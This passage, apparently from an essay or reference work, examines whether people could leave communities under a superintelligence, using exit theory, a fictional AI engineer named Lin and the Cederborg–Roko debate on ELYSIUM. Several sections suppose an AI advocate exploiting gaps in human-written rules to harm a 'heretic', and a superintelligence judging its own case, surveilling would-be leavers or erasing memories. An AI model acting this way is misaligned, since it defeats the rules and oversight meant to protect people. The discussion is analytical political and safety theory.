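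As a remedy, Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation. It would protect exit and entry by law and secure some way of founding new communities. AI agents would represent different cultures in a kind of parliament. If a regime used the principle of non-interference to lock its people in, the federation might dismantle that regime by targeted, non-violent means. Westphalian sovereignty forbids this, so the federation would replace the present order more than complete it. It is also hard to see which non-violent means would open North Korea, whose government has withstood twenty years of UN sanctions.

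Aaron Aggarwal's article describes a problem that Alexander's archipelago shares. A community that filters news and closes its border to protect its way of life also traps its members and keeps them from learning about alternatives. Aggarwal thinks a workable order needs selective defences, but leaves open whether anyone can build them.

### The six conditions under a superintelligence

None of these writers uses the six conditions of exit. The comparison that follows is this reference's own, except where it names a writer.

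States have often stopped people from leaving without giving reasons or considering their circumstances, as happened to the refuseniks and Stamose. A superintelligence could examine every case, give its reasons in writing and lift each ban on the day it stopped being necessary. But many people have left through gaps in enforcement, as some Russian conscripts still did in 2026, and a superintelligence that watched every border and every bracelet might leave no gaps.

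Governments have kept people ignorant by intercepting their post, and families have done it by taking girls out of school. A superintelligence could explain other communities to every child and check that each child has understood. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), which proposes communities that use cryptographic technology to govern themselves without nation states, holds that nobody can sign away their right to this knowledge. A community may give up music and describe the outside world as unfavourably as it likes, but it may not cut its members off from basic education or from contact with other ways of life, because "the right to exit trumps community integrity".

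People may also know about other communities but never want to join one because somebody has shaped what they want. Ramsahoye expects that AI could steer people's values so gradually that they would experience the change as their own. In the extreme case, a state could create members who have no desire to leave, so it would not need to guard its border.

Bader's inequality shows why shaping people's judgement is worse than walling them in. The Soviet Union mostly raised c, the cost of moving, by charging fees and punishing people who applied to leave. A system that shaped a woman's judgement could raise u(A), the value she puts on staying, and lower u(B), the value she puts on living elsewhere, without changing either life. We could then infer nothing from her staying, even if moving were free. Nozick's filtering process would also fail, because nobody could learn anything from where others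 chose to live.

Many people still can't emigrate because they lack the means, and this is the easiest obstacle for a superintelligence to remove. In Tegmark's scenario, the AI meets everyone's needs and runs the transport. The European Union's experience suggests that most people would still stay, because leaving also means giving up family, friends and language. The two women in Tegmark's scenario will never see their old friends again unless those friends leave too.

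Abundance could make it harder to leave the AI's care altogether. Even in Tegmark's traditional sector, where people live off the land, the AI keeps famine and disease away. The Hutterites expelled from their colony at least knew how to farm. After a few generations of machines producing everything, people who wanted to live without them might not know how.

A superintelligence could improve most on the record of states by giving people more places to go. It could build new places to live at sea, in space or in virtual worlds, so that people whom every community refused, like the passengers of the St. Louis, would still have a destination. That would answer Ramsahoye's complaint about land, but it would not help a man whose wife lives in a community that refuses to admit him. Every new place would also still be inside the order. Tegmark's AI allows a libertarian sector with no local rules,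 but the universal rules apply there too.

Reliable detection of coercion would greatly improve safety from reprisal. If an elder privately threatens a girl's parents to stop her leaving, UniGov may never find out, which is one reason its punishments have to be so savage. Let g be what the community gains by keeping her, and p the chance that UniGov discovers the threat. The expected punishment outweighs the gain only if the penalty is greater than g/p. If UniGov discovers one threat in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 100g. A superintelligence that noticed every threat could deter them with a penalty only slightly larger than g, so punishments as extreme as burning a city would be unnecessary.

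The same surveillance would reveal who was thinking of leaving. East Germany had to make applying painful to find out who really opposed it, but a superintelligence could know before anyone applied. It could also know how much each person would lose by leaving. If the ruler in the island example knew every resident's c, he could take exactly that amount from each, and no one would leave.

States have never had a reliable enforcer to make them respect the right to leave. A superintelligence could make any community let its people go, but if the superintelligence itself refused, there would be nobody to appeal to, which is the general objection to a single enforcer. A Soviet refusenik could at least hope that the US Congress would put pressure on Moscow. Under Tegmark's AI dictator, the right to leave would be only as secure as the AI's goals, so its builders would have to succeed in making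 respect for that right one of those goals before anyone depended on it.

### An engineer who knows a secret

China now has a ground for refusing exit that closely resembles the Soviet secrecy ground. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop a citizen from leaving if they
have broken technology export or import controls in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator has said that the rules are aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

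Some people need permission to leave even though they have broken no rule. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that leading AI staff at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must get approval before they go abroad. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips, though this is not a blanket ban. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site citing the same report, adds that Beijing plans to widen the requirement. Chinese engineers who want to work abroad may therefore have to choose between leaving early in their careers and staying for good.

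Lin, an imaginary engineer, knows how her company trains its best AI model. She wants to move abroad, but her government won't let her. Her case can be considered under four arrangements. The reasoning is this report's own, since none of the writers discusses a case like hers.

Under the present system, Lin has knowledge and money, and probably a destination, because companies abroad would like to hire her, but she lacks permission to leave. If her husband also needs approval to travel, officials can punish her through him. No international court or committee can hear her complaint. The government may be right that what she knows would help a rival, but nobody independent can check this or tell her when her knowledge will be out of date.

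Under UniGov, Lin walks into the embassy and flies out the next day, and her old community loses its secret. Alexander doesn't say what UniGov would do about secrets, but UniGov must deal with harms between communities, so it would have to get involved in the dispute. It might make her new community pay compensation. UniGov's first task is to prevent war, so if Lin knew how to make a weapon, it would have its own reason to hold her, and no other body could protect her from it.

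Suppose one superintelligence governs everyone under a written rule that nobody may stop a person from leaving unless her departure would seriously endanger others, and then only while the danger lasts. For an ordinary trade secret, this could work better than anything states have tried. The superintelligence could tell whether other companies had discovered the method, and lift the ban on leaving once they had. It could also choose a milder measure, such as letting Lin go and preventing only the disclosure.

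Lin's position is much worse if her secret concerns the superintelligence. Perhaps she has found that it sometimes breaks the exit rule, or she knows how to build a rival to it. The system has to decide whether her knowledge is a serious danger, which makes it a judge in its own case, as OVIR was. It has a plausible reason to keep the evidence secret, and it may even be right, because a rival superintelligence could be very dangerous, but Lin has no way to tell. The system might offer to let her leave if she lets it erase what she knows. That could pass as the least intrusive measure, though she might lose her memory of years of work.

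In the last arrangement, three powers each have a superintelligence and can deter the other two. Lin lives under one of them, and a second wants to hire her. The second power has a reason to take her in and to protest if anyone threatens her family, much as the United States did for Soviet emigrants. But rivalry also makes her secret more valuable, which gives her own government a stronger reason to keep her and makes it less likely that she can leave. ABC News links China's new rules to its growing competition with the United States in AI.

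The third power's AI system might be able to help by examining the secret in confidence, deciding whether it was still dangerous and setting a date for Lin's release. A government would be very unlikely to show such a secret to a foreign inspector, who would remember it, but it might show the secret to an AI system if it could verify that the system had deleted everything except the answer. The powers could also agree to send one another's engineers back, as the Allies agreed at Yalta to return Soviet citizens. All three would have an interest in stopping anyone who might help to create a fourth power.

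Lin probably does best with several powers and a neutral review, because she has something that others want. A sick pensioner whom no government wants might do better under the single system, which would at least give him somewhere to live.

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) prefer many centres of authority for a different reason. They doubt that people would agree on a single ethics even with unlimited time and information. They therefore want AI systems to fit the norms of different communities rather than one set of values, with institutions to manage conflicts between communities. This is a good reason not to let one superintelligence decide how everyone should live, but it does not show that several armed powers would let people move between them.

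### Can written rules protect someone from a cleverer agent?

Lin's case depended on how a system would interpret an exception. Thomas Cederborg, commenting on the ELYSIUM proposal, described a case in which rules that need no interpretation still fail. Cederborg assumes that the system enforces every rule perfectly and that every advocate perfectly represents its human.

Steve is an ordinary man with his own idea of utopia, and Bob has a different one. Bob would like a world in which nobody suffers, but he also believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate therefore looks for a way to punish Steve without breaking the rules.

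Under those rules, an advocate may create a new mind only if that mind would enthusiastically consent to being created, and may not torture it. Bob's advocate creates "OldSteve", the man Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a duty to exist. He suffers horribly, but only because of how his own mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Bob's advocate has therefore broken no rule, but Steve would find this horrifying because he regards OldSteve as a version of himself.

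The rule-makers could forbid this particular trick, but Cederborg argues that they would still fail, because an advocate cleverer than they are can find gaps that no human would notice. This is like locking a clever AI in a box that humans built. Closing every gap humans can find is not enough, so it is safer not to create an AI that wants to get out.

Roko replied that this is a problem only if the advocates are far more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. But Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, which does not help if the rules allow the harm. Roko then said that the original post had left out most of the baseline rules, and that people might negotiate them with help from AI. Roko also compared the problem to policing. People who live far apart seldom need the police, few criminals pursue a victim on another continent, and separate utopias would keep everyone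 far apart.

Roko suggested two further protections. The first would let anyone stop a computation in another utopia by giving up as many resources as the computation uses. The system would then destroy both amounts. Cederborg pointed out that people could abuse this. If everybody starts with one unit of resources, ten people who need very little could give up nine of their ten units to destroy everything nine others own, then live on the remaining unit. Roko answered that the system would have to forbid such threats, but Cederborg's ten people might want to destroy the others' resources without making any threat.

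The other protection, a "cosmic block", would keep Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Roko conceded that the advocate might still create and mistreat a mind resembling somebody else like Steve, and admitted having no fully satisfactory answer yet.

Being able to leave does not help either man. Steve already lives in his own world, about as far from Bob as anyone can get. Roko suggested that a mind like OldSteve should get the class that Alexander's UniGov teaches and the option to leave. But OldSteve already knows his alternatives and thinks it is his duty to stay.

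Governments have also exploited gaps in written rules, as Italy did when it left interceptions at sea to Libyan crews. But lawyers understood what Italy was doing and could propose a wider rule. In the case Cederborg describes, the people who wrote the rules might never understand what had gone wrong.

Cederborg seems right that no list of rules written by humans would be enough. Roko's best defence is that equally capable AIs could enforce the purpose of the rules as well as their wording. That could protect Steve, but he would then depend on the enforcers' judgement about what counts as harm, and the written rules would no longer limit that judgement much.

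Cederborg would instead give each person influence over the aims that any powerful AI may adopt concerning them. Steve could then object before Bob's advocate adopted the aim of punishing him. Roko expects this to cause more conflict than giving people separate places to control. Cederborg's proposal would also go well beyond any right people have against states, because human rights law limits what an official may do to a refusenik but does not forbid the official to wish her harm.

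### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Rulers have needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, so the threat of leaving could restrain them. A superintelligence that did all the work would lose nothing if half the population moved away. It would have less reason than the Soviet Union did to stop people from leaving, so leaving might be easier. But people could no longer use the threat of leaving to get better treatment, which is the main way exit was supposed to help those who stay.

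States also rely on people to guard their borders, and those people sometimes refuse. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin, opened the gate without orders because he saw no other way to deal with the crowd. Machines that followed the system's instructions exactly would never open a gate without orders. They would also never take a bribe, or turn back Roma out of prejudice unless someone had built that prejudice into them.

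A person who disputes a state's decision can usually find somebody able to understand it. The Russian commission that reviewed secrecy refusals, for instance, could judge whether a secret still mattered. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines whether an authority can be legitimate when it is radically more capable than the people it governs. It applies six tests drawn from political theory, institutional design and AI safety research, and argues that such a gap makes several impossible to pass. People refused exit by a superintelligence might therefore need another AI to tell them whether the refusal was justified, and they would have to trust that AI too.

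One advantage of a superintelligence over a ruler like Stalin is that developers can try to shape its aims. If they could do this reliably, it might protect exit because it valued exit, without needing a guarantor to watch it. We cannot learn from the record of states whether developers will succeed, because no state has had an enforcer designed to value exit.

A superintelligence would also have a better excuse than any state for letting nobody live outside its order. An engineer who left the Soviet Union could take a secret to an existing rival, but a group that left a superintelligence's order might be able to build a new rival, perhaps one dangerous to everybody. Tegmark's AI forbids building such a rival in every sector, and any superintelligence that kept this ban would want to know what the people who left were building. It could let them leave on the condition that they had no advanced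 computers and accepted occasional inspections, but they would still live under its most important rule, the ban itself.
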